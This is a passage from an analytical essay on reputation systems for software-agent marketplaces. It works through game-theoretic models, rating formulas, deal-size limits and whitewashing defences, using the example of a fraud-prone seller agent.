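Only some kinds of doubt sustain cooperation. Kreps and colleagues also tried a version in which one player may enjoy cooperating when the other side cooperates too. If only one player is suspected of this, and everyone knows that the other has the ordinary payoffs, both defect throughout. If each suspects it of the other, cooperation can last until near the end, but only if each side expects it to. Still, a little doubt can be enough. Even if a player knows that its opponent is not playing tit-for-tat, cooperation can survive as long as the opponent isn't sure that the player knows.

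Andreoni and Miller tested this model directly in an experiment, reported in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and found that it predicted behaviour well. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread and less successful ones die out. Partial cooperation sometimes flourished for long periods, but defectors eventually exploited it and it disappeared. In a market where strategies spread this way, a long spell of honest trade is therefore weak evidence that the honesty is stable.

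### How much a patient seller can count on

Most marketplaces have no announced last sale. For open-ended games, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved that even a small chance that a seller is committed to honest work guarantees a patient seller a good income. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) illustrate their result in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* with a small game that fits a seller of reports. In each period, a new buyer places a large or small order, and the seller either does the work honestly or fabricates it. Honest work earns the seller 2 on a large order and 0 on a small one, while fabrication earns 3 and 1. Buyers prefer the large order if they think honest work is more likely than not.

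Suppose first that later buyers see exactly what the seller did. A buyer places a small order only if they think the chance of honest work is at most 50%. If the work is honest anyway, Bayes' rule at least doubles the belief that the seller is committed. A belief that starts at 1% can double at most six times without passing 100%. So a strategic seller who always works honestly receives at most six small orders, and after that it earns 2 in every period. Its average income, weighted by the discount factor β, is at least 2β⁶, which is 1.88 at β = 0.99 and 1.06 at β = 0.9. The seller can always choose this strategy, so it earns at least this much in any equilibrium.

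Fudenberg and Levine extended the result to noisy ratings. For any income below 2, a patient enough seller can guarantee at least that much on average, measured from the start of the game.

The argument holds only if buyers see honest work even in periods when they doubted they would get it. They do in the small game, because a doubtful buyer still orders something. In Tern's market, a doubtful buyer places no order, and a seller that nobody hires can't show that it would work honestly. The guarantee therefore doesn't automatically apply there.

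### Why noisy ratings eventually expose an imitator

Cripps and colleagues studied what happens after a great many periods. They assumed that ratings are noisy, so either kind of work can get either rating, but that one kind gets good ratings more often than the other. They also assumed that buyers have one clearly best response to a committed seller, and that a strategic seller facing that response would gain by cheating. In every equilibrium of such a game, buyers eventually learn that a strategic seller is strategic, as their belief that it is committed goes to zero with probability one.

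A strategic seller will cheat at least some of the time. If buyers expected it to work honestly every time, they would blame each bad rating on bad luck and keep placing the same orders. Cheating would then lose the seller no business, so it would cheat. Because it sometimes cheats, its ratings run slightly worse than a committed seller's, and with enough ratings, buyers can tell that it is strategic.

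A single fraud does little damage to a strong reputation. Suppose honest work gets a good rating 90% of the time and fabricated work 50% of the time, because many buyers can't spot a fake. A strategic seller that fabricates one job in ten then gets good ratings 86% of the time. If buyers know these rates and are 99% sure that a particular seller is committed to honest work, one bad rating lowers their confidence only to 98.6%.

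A strategic seller's reputation falls slowly. At those rates, buyers' belief that the seller is honest takes about 570 sales on average to fall from 99% to 50%, or about 13,000 if the seller fabricates one job in fifty. These figures only give a sense of scale, because in an equilibrium the rate of cheating would change as the belief changed. Exposing an imitator can thus take longer than most software agents stay in use. The theorem describes only the limit and puts no bound on how long a marketplace will take to find the imitators.

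This result is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's, though the two seem to conflict, because they hold different things fixed. Fudenberg and Levine start from a given initial belief and ask how patient the seller must be to be sure of a good income, while Cripps and colleagues fix the seller's patience and let time run. As the belief falls, the seller would need more patience to be sure of that income, and eventually it doesn't have enough.

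If all ratings were exact, a seller could feign honesty forever, because a single fraud would expose it and end its good income. Better detection therefore shortens fraud and can also remove the reason for it.

Exposure does not always end honest trade. Even when buyers know that the seller is strategic, it may still do some honest work to avoid losing future orders. With the 90% and 50% ratings above, a patient seller in the small game can earn between 1 and 1.75 per period after exposure, depending on which equilibrium the market reaches. It earns 1 if it always fabricates and buyers, expecting this, place only small orders. To earn more, it needs some large orders, which buyers place only when they expect at least an even chance of honest work.

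### Changing how much of the past buyers see

In the model of Cripps and colleagues, buyers see the complete list of past ratings, which eventually exposes the seller, but a marketplace could show buyers less information.

In the model in *Limited Records and Reputation* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2009), each buyer sees only what the seller did in the last K periods. A committed seller always has a clean record. A strategic seller that cheats has a visible fraud on its record for K periods, then looks committed again.

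This produces cycles. While the fraud is still visible, buyers know for certain that the seller is strategic, yet they gradually trust it with more because they expect it to behave for now to earn a clean record. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble. Each informed buyer profits from the trade and helps inflate the seller's standing, and the loss falls on a later buyer who sees only a clean record.

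Bayes' rule gives an idea of how long the record must be. Suppose 10% of sellers are committed, and each strategic seller waits for a clean record, cheats once, and starts again. A strategic seller then has a clean record in one period out of K + 1. With K = 10, strategic sellers with clean records make up 90%/11, or about 8.2% of all sellers, compared with the 10% who are committed. A buyer who sees a clean record then has only a 55% chance of honest work, which is too low for a buyer with Tern's prices. The chance rises to 62.5% at K = 14 and 70% at K = 20.

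One advantage of short records is that old frauds drop out of view, so buyers can always come to believe again that a seller is committed, and building trust always remains rewarding. Liu and Skrzypacz can therefore guarantee the seller a minimum income at every moment of the game, while the Fudenberg–Levine guarantee applies only at the beginning. This benefits the seller more than the buyer at the top of the cycle.

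A seller can cycle between building up its rating and exploiting it without committing fraud. *Pricing for the Stars* models a seller of fixed quality whose reviews depend partly on price and whose displayed rating gives weight to recent reviews. The seller repeats this cycle, which slows buyers' learning about its quality.

*Sustainable reputations with rating systems* (Ekmekci, 2011) models a central platform that sees every noisy rating but shows buyers only a current label from a finite set, such as one to five stars. The platform chooses the rule that turns ratings into labels. Hiding information this way doesn't help if everyone knows that the seller is strategic. But if there is some chance that the seller is committed, a suitable rule can preserve the value of the seller's reputation forever.

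The label works by mixing sellers together. A buyer who sees five stars can't look up the thousands of ratings behind them, so the belief attached to five stars never has to fall to zero, however long a particular seller has been trading. The seller can still lose its fifth star, and the orders that come with it, after a bad rating, so it keeps a reason to work honestly. Ekmekci's result shows that a good rule and a good equilibrium exist, but not that any five-star system will work or that buyers and sellers will find the good equilibrium.

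| | What buyers see | Accuracy | What can happen in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cripps and colleagues | Every past rating | Noisy | Buyers identify the strategic seller |
| Liu and Skrzypacz | The last K actions | Exact | Trust builds up and the seller exploits it, in cycles |
| Ekmekci | A label chosen by a platform | Noisy | Reputation lasts, under a suitable rule |

The decisive difference between the first and last rows is whether buyers can access the old ratings. Agent marketplaces have begun to use public registries such as ERC-8004, which keeps feedback on a public ledger. Any buyer's software can reconstruct the full history from that ledger, so a platform that reads from it can't really hide old ratings behind a label, though a private platform that keeps its own records can. The ledger's openness is its main selling point, but it rules out the only design in the table that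 makes reputation last.

I would be careful about concluding that secrecy is better. The platform in Ekmekci's model always follows its announced rule and never sells stars. Also, in all three models, the seller keeps one identity for life. A seller that can start again under a new name escapes its old ratings, whether or not buyers can see those ratings.

### What eBay sellers did before they left

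Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, tested some of these ideas on human sellers. They assembled a panel of eBay seller histories to compare each seller's business before and after a bad rating.

The average seller's weekly sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. At those rates, 100 weekly sales would become 163 after ten weeks of growth, or 43 after ten weeks of decline. A 2006 draft by Cabral and Hortaçsu estimated the rates at 7% and −7%, so the estimated drop in the growth rate hardly changed between versions.

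Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less harm to sales. One would expect this if sellers are strategic, because a seller with a damaged reputation has less to protect and may put in less effort. But later ratings may also arrive faster because buyers find it easier to complain about a seller that already has a negative rating, or because a supplier's failure causes a seller to disappoint several customers in a row.

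Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave eBay. And just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their own lifetime average.

That last finding fits the cooperate-then-defect strategy but doesn't establish that sellers used it. Some may have planned to cheat before leaving. Others may have lost interest and shipped late, or left because bad ratings had ruined their business. A panel of ratings can't easily separate these cases, since in each one a run of complaints appears and then the ratings stop. The study does establish that buyers reacted strongly to a first bad rating and that sellers often drew complaints before they left.

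People who run markets provide clearer cases of planned exit. The administrators of Evolution, an anonymous online market, held bitcoins that belonged to its traders and chose when to leave with them. They disappeared in March 2015 with bitcoins worth an estimated $34 million at the time, according to *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021).

### When only the operator knows the end date

An operator can retire a software agent at any time without telling anyone. This changes the backward induction argument, which depends on both sides knowing which round is the last.

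Suppose Tern's operator has secretly decided to stop after 200 sales. On sale 199, cheating would bring in $10, but the bad rating would put off the last buyer. Delivering brings in $6 and leaves that buyer willing to pay, so Tern can cheat on sale 200 for another $10, making $16 in total. The same comparison holds on every earlier sale, so Tern delivers 199 genuine reports and one fake. If buyers had known when Tern would stop and had believed with 10% probability that it was committed to delivering, it would have started to risk cheating five sales before the end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows more generally that, in games between two strategic players, a very small departure from common knowledge about the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

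Buyers can still gain on average when the end date is hidden. If one sale in a hundred is a last sale, and buyers can't tell which, the average buyer gains 0.99 × $6 − 0.01 × $10, or $5.84.

But an operator that chooses when to cheat will wait for an order like the one for a hundred reports, paid for with $1,000 in advance. That buyer gains $600 if Tern is honest and loses $1,000 if it isn't. Suppose 60% of sellers with Tern's record are committed and the rest have been waiting for such an order. The buyer then loses $40 on average, even though nearly every earlier sale was honest. The buyer needs to know how likely the seller is to cheat on an order of this size, and a success rate from small sales is little evidence of that.

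The assumption that a seller's type never changes is also doubtful for software. An operator can replace the program behind an agent overnight, or sell the identity, and the ratings remain attached to it. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a realistic model of lasting reputations needs some source of new uncertainty like this. If buyers think a seller may have changed, they never become fully certain of its type, so recent ratings keep their influence and the seller still has a reason to earn good ones. The drawback is that an old record may describe a program or operator that has since been replaced.

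Agent marketplaces may also give weaker warning signs than eBay. A human seller whose standards slip usually collects complaints over days or weeks. A program can fill every order honestly until noon and fabricate every report after that. If it accepts a hundred prepaid orders before any buyer checks a report, its record will still be perfect when it leaves.

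## How scores weigh early, recent and small transactions

Every method of combining ratings into a single score gives some transactions more weight than others. The weights determine how cheaply an operator can build a good record and how much fraud it can then commit before buyers turn away. An operator that knows the weights can plan its transactions accordingly.

### The beta score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, start from the idea that a seller has some unknown chance p of satisfying its next buyer. Before any ratings arrive, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After r good ratings and s bad ones, each value is likely in proportion to pʳ(1 − p)ˢ, which statisticians call a beta distribution. The score is the average of that distribution:

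(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

A seller with no ratings scores 0.5, and one with seven good ratings and one bad scores 0.8. The formula also gives higher scores to longer records of good ratings, from 0.8 for three out of three to 0.9997 for three thousand out of three thousand.

Suppose Tern completes 50 good deals and then cheats five buyers. Its score falls from 0.98 to 51/57, or 0.89. Many buyers would still accept that. If buyers refuse sellers below 0.8, Tern can cheat 12 of them before its score drops too low. After 500 good deals, it can cheat 125.

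The formula reacts so weakly because the beta model, as ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) point out, gives each party a fixed chance of success. If that were true, the order of the ratings wouldn't matter, and five frauds in a row at the end would mean no more than five failures scattered over the record. The assumption fails for a bot that starts defecting, because its chance of success drops.

### What a forgetting factor changes

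Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a *forgetting factor*, a number φ below 1 that multiplies all the old ratings each time a new one arrives. At φ = 0.9, the latest rating has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. The marketplace needs to store only the running totals of r and s.

| | Plain beta score | Forgetting factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| After 50 good deals | 0.98 | 0.92 |
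| After 5 bad deals | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| After 20 more good deals | 0.92 | 0.88 |

With forgetting, Tern can cheat only two buyers before its score drops below 0.8, whether it starts with 50 good deals or 500. But frauds lose weight as fast as honest sales, so 20 good deals bring the score back to 0.88, close to the highest it can reach.

That maximum exists because the weights of all past ratings add up to at most 1/(1 − φ), which is equivalent to ten ratings at φ = 0.9. The highest possible score is therefore (2 − φ)/(3 − 2φ), or about 0.917 at φ = 0.9. A seller with twenty good deals already has 0.907. Buyers then have little reason to prefer a seller with five thousand honest sales, and that seller's operator has less to lose by ruining its reputation. So a low forgetting factor reduces the number of buyers an agent can cheat, but also makes its reputation quicker to replace.

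An agent can also cheat at a steady rate while keeping its score high enough that buyers keep buying. Tern's buyers break even when a report has a 62.5% chance of being genuine. If they treat the score as that chance and buy whenever it is high enough, Tern can fabricate about three in ten reports indefinitely at φ = 0.9, and more than a third under the plain score.

### Scores that fall fast and rise slowly

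Forgetting treats good and bad news alike. Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, designed a score for peer-to-peer networks that reacts more strongly when behaviour gets worse. It combines the average rating in the current period, R, with the average over a fixed number of earlier periods, H. It then adds a correction for the difference between them. With the weights from one of their tests, the score is

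0.2R + 0.8H + g(R − H),

where g is 0.05 if the seller has improved and 0.2 if it has got worse.

They also propose calculating H pessimistically, by weighting each past period by 1/R. A period in which only one job in ten was honest then counts ten times as much as a perfect one. The result is the harmonic mean, which a single low value can lower sharply.

The next table shows a seller that behaves perfectly for a long time, does 10% of its work honestly for one period, and then behaves perfectly again. H covers five periods.

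| | Ordinary average | Pessimistic average |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bad period | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After the bad period | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| After each of the next five periods | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| After the sixth | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the lasting penalty comes from the pessimistic average. The different values of g deepen the first drop but have little effect afterwards. Under both versions, the penalty disappears once the bad period falls outside the memory.

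Srivatsa and colleagues tested the score in a simulated network of about 1,024 nodes, where malicious nodes switched between good and bad behaviour every ten time units. They measured an attacker's loss as the average amount by which its real behaviour was better than its score, with undeserved trust counting as negative. The losses with memories of 5, 10 and 15 periods were in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. Longer memory may not explain all of the increase, because the test with the longest memory also gave more weight to history than the test with the shortest. Under a score without these defences, the loss was close to zero.

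An attacker that knows how many past periods a score covers can time its cycle of good and bad behavior to match and limit the effort it needs. Covering more periods slows each cycle but requires more storage. One solution is to keep detailed averages for recent periods and coarser ones for older periods, so that eight stored numbers cover 256 periods. When scores covered only the last ten periods, a node that had behaved badly for 100 periods regained its standing in ten. The coarser records prevented this, although a node could still erase its past by waiting 256 periods.

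These results are of little use for judging a seller that cheats once and leaves, because the cost is an average over unlimited time and one fraud, however large, has no effect on it. The simulated attackers also followed preset patterns and didn't look for the most profitable one. Hazard and Singh (2009) proposed measuring how a reputation system responds to an agent that tries to maximise its own utility, which is closer to how a cheating operator behaves.

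The harsher rule also lowers honest sellers' scores. If a perfect seller has one unlucky period in which half its ratings are bad, its score under the pessimistic version is 0.80, then about 0.88 for the next five periods.

### How many ratings to show

Many marketplaces simply show the average of the last n ratings. In *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, Aperjis and Johari (2010) look for the value of n that makes honesty the seller's best choice under the widest range of conditions.

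The effect of window length depends partly on how buyers respond to a bad rating. Tern makes $4 more by fabricating one report than it would have made honestly. Suppose buyers pay $4 plus $6 times the average of its last n ratings. One bad rating then lowers the price by $6/n on each of the next n sales. The total loss is $6 whatever the window length, but a longer window spreads it further into the future, where it matters less to the operator. If buyers instead pay $10 for a perfect window and $4 for anything less, Tern loses its whole $6 margin on each of the next n sales.

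The table gives the loss at β = 0.95 per sale, assuming that Tern cheats once and then stays honest.

| Ratings in the window | Price follows the average | Buyers insist on a perfect window |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5.16 | $25.79 |
| 10 | $4.57 | $45.74 |
| 20 | $3.66 | $73.13 |
| 50 | $2.10 | $105.23 |

In the first case, a window of ten deters the fraud but a window of twenty doesn't. In the second, a longer window is always better, but the difference matters only to a patient operator. At β = 0.5, the loss is $5.81 with five ratings and $6.00 with fifty.

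Requiring a perfect record within the window would also punish honest sellers for every mistaken complaint. With any fixed window, the operator knows exactly when a fraud will disappear from view, and that knowledge drives the cycles of trust and exploitation in Liu and Skrzypacz's model.

### Cheap sales and one expensive fraud

Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned by rating each other favourably and making honest sales beforehand. The buyer became suspicious just before paying, according to Jøsang and Ismail.

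A seller can exploit *value imbalance* by earning a good score on cheap transactions and then cheating on an expensive one. If it makes 20 honest sales at $5 each and then takes $2,000 for something it never delivers, its sales are 95% honest by count but about 5% honest by value.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to ratings of high-value transactions, so that many trivial sales can't dominate the score. This makes the fraud against the $2,000 buyer obvious to later buyers. But a simple percentage weighted by value would not have warned the $2,000 buyer, because the seller's score before the fraud was 100% with or without the weighting.

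The buyer's software can give a warning if it weights each past sale by its value relative to the order it is about to place. For a $2,000 order, each $5 sale would count as 1/400 of a good rating. The 20 sales then add up to r = 0.05, and the beta score is 1.05/2.05, or 0.51, barely above the 0.5 a stranger would get. For another $5 order, the same record gives 0.95. To reach 0.9 for a $2,000 order, the seller would need $16,000 of honest sales.

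Weighting by value works only if the sales are real. The facilitators in Ling and colleagues' data paid about a quarter of a cent per payment on average. At that rate, an operator could move $2,000 between two of its own wallets for almost nothing and gain as much weight as 400 genuine $5 sales. If the score counted the number of sales instead, the operator would at least have to fake 400 payments to get the same weight. A 3% marketplace commission would raise the cost of the fake $2,000 sale to $60.

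A marketplace can also weight each rating by the rater's reputation. In Jøsang and Ismail's version, a good rating taken alone counts as 0.63 of a rating if the rater has five good ratings and no bad ones, 0.29 if the rater has three good and three bad, and zero if the rater has no record. This rule prevents new wallets from inflating a score, but it also discards complaints from defrauded first-time buyers.

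Srivatsa and colleagues instead give more weight to raters whose past ratings resemble the buyer's own. In their simulations, this worked better than weighting raters by reputation when many nodes were malicious and colluded. It requires buyers and raters to have dealt with some of the same sellers.

In *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces*, Kolonin and colleagues (2019) simulated a market where ratings were weighted by transaction value. They judged the system by its "security" (protection from scams) and "equity" (how accurately it assesses participants' real qualities). These goals can conflict. An honest agent that sells $5 translations may be as reliable as one that sells $2,000 audits, but it needs 400 times as many sales to build the same record.

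Yamamoto and Hayashi (2025), in *Designing Reputation Systems for Manufacturing Data Trading Markets*, simulated a market of 2,000 sellers and 2,000 buyers that adjusted their strategies by trial and error. They compared five scoring systems, including a beta score and one that gives older ratings less weight. PeerTrust, which takes account of raters' credibility, matched prices to quality most closely and kept any seller from dominating the market.

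This doesn't show that PeerTrust resists a bot that cooperates first and defects later. The sellers could emphasise price, quality or trust, or follow a standard mix, but none could build trust in order to cheat. Their reward included the buyer's satisfaction as well as their own profit, so unlike a cheating operator, they had a reason to please buyers.

### Limits on deal size

All the scores above react to a fraud after it has happened. A limit on deal size reduces what the first victim can lose, whatever the operator's intentions.

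In the opening example, Tern gained $400 more by faking the $1,000 order than by filling it, and lost $360 of income while it rebuilt its reputation. Honest work costs 40% of the price, so faking an order of D dollars gains an extra 0.4D. That gain is less than the $360 loss when D is below $900, so an order limit of just under $900 would have kept Tern honest.

The limit has to cover everything that buyers have paid for but not yet checked. If it applied only to single orders, Tern could accept ten orders of $100 and fake them all. A buyer that wants a hundred reports could still get them in two batches of fifty if it can verify the first batch before paying for the second, though verifying supplier reports may take weeks.

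Marketplaces can let the limit grow with a seller's record. For example, a limit of $40 plus half the value of confirmed honest sales would reach $240 after ten weeks and pass $900 in week 24 if Tern sold four reports a week for the first ten weeks and ten a week after that. If the limit keeps growing, a bot can wait until the permitted fraud is worth more than its reputation. To deter the bot, the limit must stop at $900 unless Tern's honest income also grows. A safe limit therefore depends on the income the seller would lose, and the number of past sales is at best a rough guide to that.

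Economists have studied gradual growth of this kind as *starting small*. In Watson's (1999) model, from *Starting small and renegotiation*, two partners who are unsure about each other jointly set the stakes of their relationship, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. Watson (2002), in *Starting Small and Commitment*, found that in the most efficient equilibria of such a partnership, the partners generally begin with low stakes and raise them, and the different types of player separate quickly. Two good partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they are about each other at first.

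In a marketplace, separation would mean that the cheats reveal themselves while the stakes are still low. Whether they do depends on how fast the stakes grow. Take the freight-booking agent from Gatta and colleagues' baseline, which earns a 6% fee when honest and can take 70% of the business in its hands. For each dollar of business, cheating now brings in 70 cents. Waiting a week brings in 6 cents and then the chance to take 70 cents on each dollar of a larger volume. If volume grows by a factor g each week, and if the cost of starting again is left out, waiting is better when

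0.06 + 0.7βg > 0.7.

At β = 0.90, this means growth of more than about 1.6% a week. Slower growth would make an impatient cheat take the money early, when there is little to take. But at 1.6% a week, an honest newcomer would need more than five years to grow from $10 of business a week to $1,000. At β = 0.95, the cheat prefers to wait even if volume doesn't grow.

Buyers can also start small on their own by placing a trial order. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models a firm looking for a supplier in a less developed country. The firm can invest in a large project at once, run a small trial first, or look for another supplier. A trial costs money and delays the project, so it makes sense only when the firm is neither too confident nor too doubtful about the supplier.

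That middle range can be wide, as Tern's $1,000 order shows. The hundred reports are worth $1,600 to the buyer if they are genuine. Suppose a trial costs $50, reveals for certain whether the seller can do the work, and causes a delay that reduces the value of the later profit by 1%. If the buyer has no other supplier, a trial is the best choice when the buyer thinks the chance of success is between about 8% and 94%. At 70%, ordering at once yields an average gain of $120, while running a trial first yields about $366.

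The calculation works when the buyer is unsure of a supplier's ability, which is the main uncertainty in Rauch and Watson's model. A supplier that can't do the work will fail a sufficiently thorough trial, but one that can do it and intends to cheat later will pass on purpose. If all the doubtful sellers intend to cheat later, the buyer learns nothing from spending the $50.

Starting small also favours established sellers. Rauch and Watson find that a new supplier struggles to win business because the buyer already knows its current supplier is good. They cite a 1992 survey in which US buyers said they preferred to stay with suppliers they knew. In the example with growing limits, an honest Tern in week 10 would have to split the $1,000 order into at least three batches, even as the limit rose, so a buyer in a hurry would go elsewhere.

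### When down-weighting early cooperation deters

Giving less weight to an agent's first, old or low-value sales makes a good score take longer to earn. This deters cheating only if the operator earns less during that extra time. Tern earned $24 a week as a newcomer and $60 once established, so each week of rebuilding cost it $36. If newcomers earned $54 a week, ten weeks of rebuilding would cost only $60, and a fraud on any order above $150 would be profitable.

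Even when rebuilding is costly, more of it can have only a limited effect. The table shows the income Tern loses, calculated at a difference of $36 a week.

| Weeks to rebuild | β = 1 | β = 0.95 per week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $360 | $274 |
| 20 | $720 | $439 |
| 50 | $1,800 | $631 |
| Never rebuilt | No limit | $684 |

At β = 0.95, no waiting period can deter a fraud that brings in more than $684 extra, which Tern could get from an order of about $1,710. Lengthening the wait from 20 weeks to 50 adds $192 to the deterrent but keeps every honest newcomer on the lower income for another 30 weeks. The wait doesn't deter an operator that plans to leave for good, because it won't rebuild its reputation, so only a limit on deal size contains the damage.

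Reducing the weight of old sales keeps an agent from using a long honest record as cover for many frauds, but it also lets the agent's score recover sooner after it cheats. Ignoring the first few sales doesn't speed up recovery, but it affects every newcomer. Reducing the weight of cheap sales is the most effective against value imbalance, because the operator then has to make honest sales of roughly the same value as those on which it plans to cheat.

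All these figures assume the operator starts building its next identity only after ruining the last one. If it prepares a second agent while the first is still trading, it can switch to the second on the day of the fraud and avoid most of the lost income.

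## Replacing and multiplying identities

In the earlier examples, an operator lost income after cheating while it rebuilt its reputation. *Whitewashing* (returning under a new name) limits that loss. *Sybil identities* (other names the operator secretly controls) can reduce it further by giving the new agent ratings it would otherwise have to earn.

### Why newcomers pay for other people's frauds

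In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) asked how much cooperation a market can sustain when new names are free. In their model, players meet in random pairs each period and play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection earns each 0. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. After each period, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but not who is behind it.

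If players can't change names, a mild punishment is enough, in which the other players defect against anyone who broke the rules in the previous period. This fails when names can be changed freely, because a cheat takes a new name and the other players cooperate with it as a newcomer.

Players could instead all defect forever after a single defection anywhere in the market. In theory this would deter all cheating and let newcomers be treated fairly, but one malicious player or one mistyped command would end all cooperation. Under a softer rule, players would mistreat newcomers only after a period in which somebody defected. But if 1,000 players each make a mistake 1% of the time, only about one period in 23,000 is free of defections, so newcomers would nearly always be mistreated.

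The arrangement that survives mistakes is one in which newcomers "pay their dues". When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player defects with probability q. Cheating another player gains 1. The cheat then has to return as a newcomer, if it is still in the market, which has probability 1 − α. With probability 1 − α it meets an established player, and the dues cost it 2 whenever that player defects. With probability α it meets another newcomer, and it misses the extra 1 that an established player could have taken. If mistakes are rare and the market is large, cheating doesn't pay when

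(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] ≥ 1, or q ≥ 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)].

Each defection against a newcomer gives the established player 1 more and the newcomer 2 less, so the market loses a net 1. At the lowest workable q, the average loss per player per period is α/(2 − α).

| Players replaced each period | How often established players cheat the newcomers they meet | Income lost, compared with full cooperation |
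|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 58% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 69% | 11.1% |

Over their whole time in the market, each player loses only about half of what one honest trade earns. The loss matters most in markets with high turnover, where many trades involve a newcomer.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) does substantially better if α is below 0.3, mistakes are rare, and the market is large enough for some mistakes to happen anyway. An established player must expect to earn more than a newcomer, or it would cheat and come back as a newcomer. Taking from newcomers and giving to established players creates that gap with the least lost trade, because each defection lowers a newcomer's income and raises an established player's. Starting newcomers on small deals only holds down their income, so it loses more trade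 to create the same gap.

The proof also covers rules that tie the treatment of newcomers to the number of recent frauds, so that honest newcomers lose little when frauds are few. In a large market, one more fraud hardly changes the total, so no cheat expects its own fraud to make it harder to come back under a new identity.

In practice, the dues newcomers face are usually milder than outright cheating. Friedman and Resnick report that people who traded cards for the game Magic online expected the partner without a reputation to send its card first, and that an eBay seller might ship at once to an established buyer but wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear. Tern's ten weeks at $24 instead of $60 have the same effect.

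### Low, adaptive and paid starting reputations

A marketplace can choose how much trust a new name gets. Zhang, Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *Social Norms for Online Communities*, give a condition that this choice must meet. Let V(K) be the expected future income of an agent with the starting reputation K, V(θ) the same for an agent with its present reputation θ, and w the cost of switching names. Nobody gains by whitewashing if

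V(K) − V(θ) ≤ w for every reputation θ.

When new names are free, w is zero, and the marketplace has to treat a stranger no better than it treats a proven cheat.

Zhang and colleagues calculated how newcomers' starting reputation affects a community whose members ask one another for services. Reputations run from 0 to 3, and a member reported for breaking the rules drops to 0. Under one fixed rule about whom to serve, a higher starting reputation raised total welfare, but also the gain from whitewashing. When they chose the best rule for each case, the highest starting reputation was best only if services took few resources to provide. If services took more, starting newcomers at 0 was best, as long as any cooperation was possible.

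They also derive a switching cost that prevents whitewashing under any rule of this kind:

(b + c) / [1 − β(1 − α)(1 − ε)],

where b is what a service is worth to its recipient, c is what it costs to provide, and ε is the chance of a false report. With their values (b = 10, c = 1, β = 0.8, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.2), the cost comes to about 26, or 2.6 times the worth of one service. The condition assumes that an agent whitewashes only once, which is a generous assumption about software.

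It also requires more than a market needs to prevent fraud. After faking the $1,000 order, Tern's old name is worth nothing, because nobody buys from it. At β = 0.95, a fresh name that earns $24 a week for ten weeks and $60 a week from then on is worth about $911, so a new name would have to cost that much to deter the operator from returning. But the fraud gains only $400 over honest work and costs $274 in lost income, so a re-entry cost of about $126 is enough to make it unprofitable, even though an operator that had already committed fraud would still pay that much to whitewash.

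In *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network*, Gupta and Singh (2013) calculated how low the reputation given to newcomers must be for a member that cooperates to do better than one that never shares anything and takes a new name every round. In their file-sharing network, a member's reputation is the share of requests it has fulfilled, and the higher its reputation, the more likely other members are to serve it. If the average reputation is 0.5, the cooperator does better in the long run only if newcomers start at 0.036 or less. At 0.036, by their formula, a newcomer gets about one request in ten served, while an established cooperator gets about seven in ten.

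Gupta and Singh propose adjusting the starting reputation to the amount of whitewashing, to spare honest newcomers. Members count arrivals, subtract the network's expected growth and the departures of members with good reputations, and treat the remainder as whitewashers. The starting reputation falls as this number rises.

The estimate would work badly on a public agent registry. A whitewasher can return without deleting its old identity, so its return looks like growth in the registry. When an honest seller quits after poor ratings and a real newcomer takes its place, the two look like one whitewasher. The adjustment also can't penalize an individual cheat for returning because, as Friedman and Resnick explain, one more whitewasher hardly changes the count. It can deter whitewashing only by lowering the starting reputation for everyone.

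An entry fee makes the dues explicit. If the market shares the fees among existing members, no wealth is lost and newcomers can receive full trust from the first day. But members who expect a short stay won't recover their fee, and others may stay only to collect a share. A given fee also matters less to some people than to others. Friedman and Resnick consider a market with α = 0.1 and some wealthy players, to whom money matters a hundredth as much as to the rest. An ordinary player earns at most 10 over its stay, so it won't pay more than 10 to enter. A wealthy player who cheats gains 1 and has to pay the fee again with probability 0.9, so deterring it takes a fee of at least 111, which would keep out ordinary players.

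Agent marketplaces vary even more widely, from sellers of five-cent queries to agents that handle freight payments. A refundable deposit would be easier on honest sellers, but someone would have to decide when a seller should forfeit it.

### A damaged name or a new one

An agent that cheats doesn't always need a new identity. Gatta and colleagues compare an agent that has to restart after a fraud with one that keeps its old identity. In the second case, the fraud counts as one very bad rating, which moves the score only part of the way towards zero.

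Suppose the agent's reputation level and depth are both 0.9, and each period's result gets a weight of 0.1. One fraud lowers the level to 0.81. The depth rises slightly, to 0.905, because the fraudulent period still counts as activity. Business, as a share of the maximum, is the square root of level times depth, so it falls from 0.90 to 0.86. In a market where a perfect reputation attracts $1,000 a week, the agent steals $630 and its weekly business drops from $900 to $856, whereas a forced restart would have cut it to $10.

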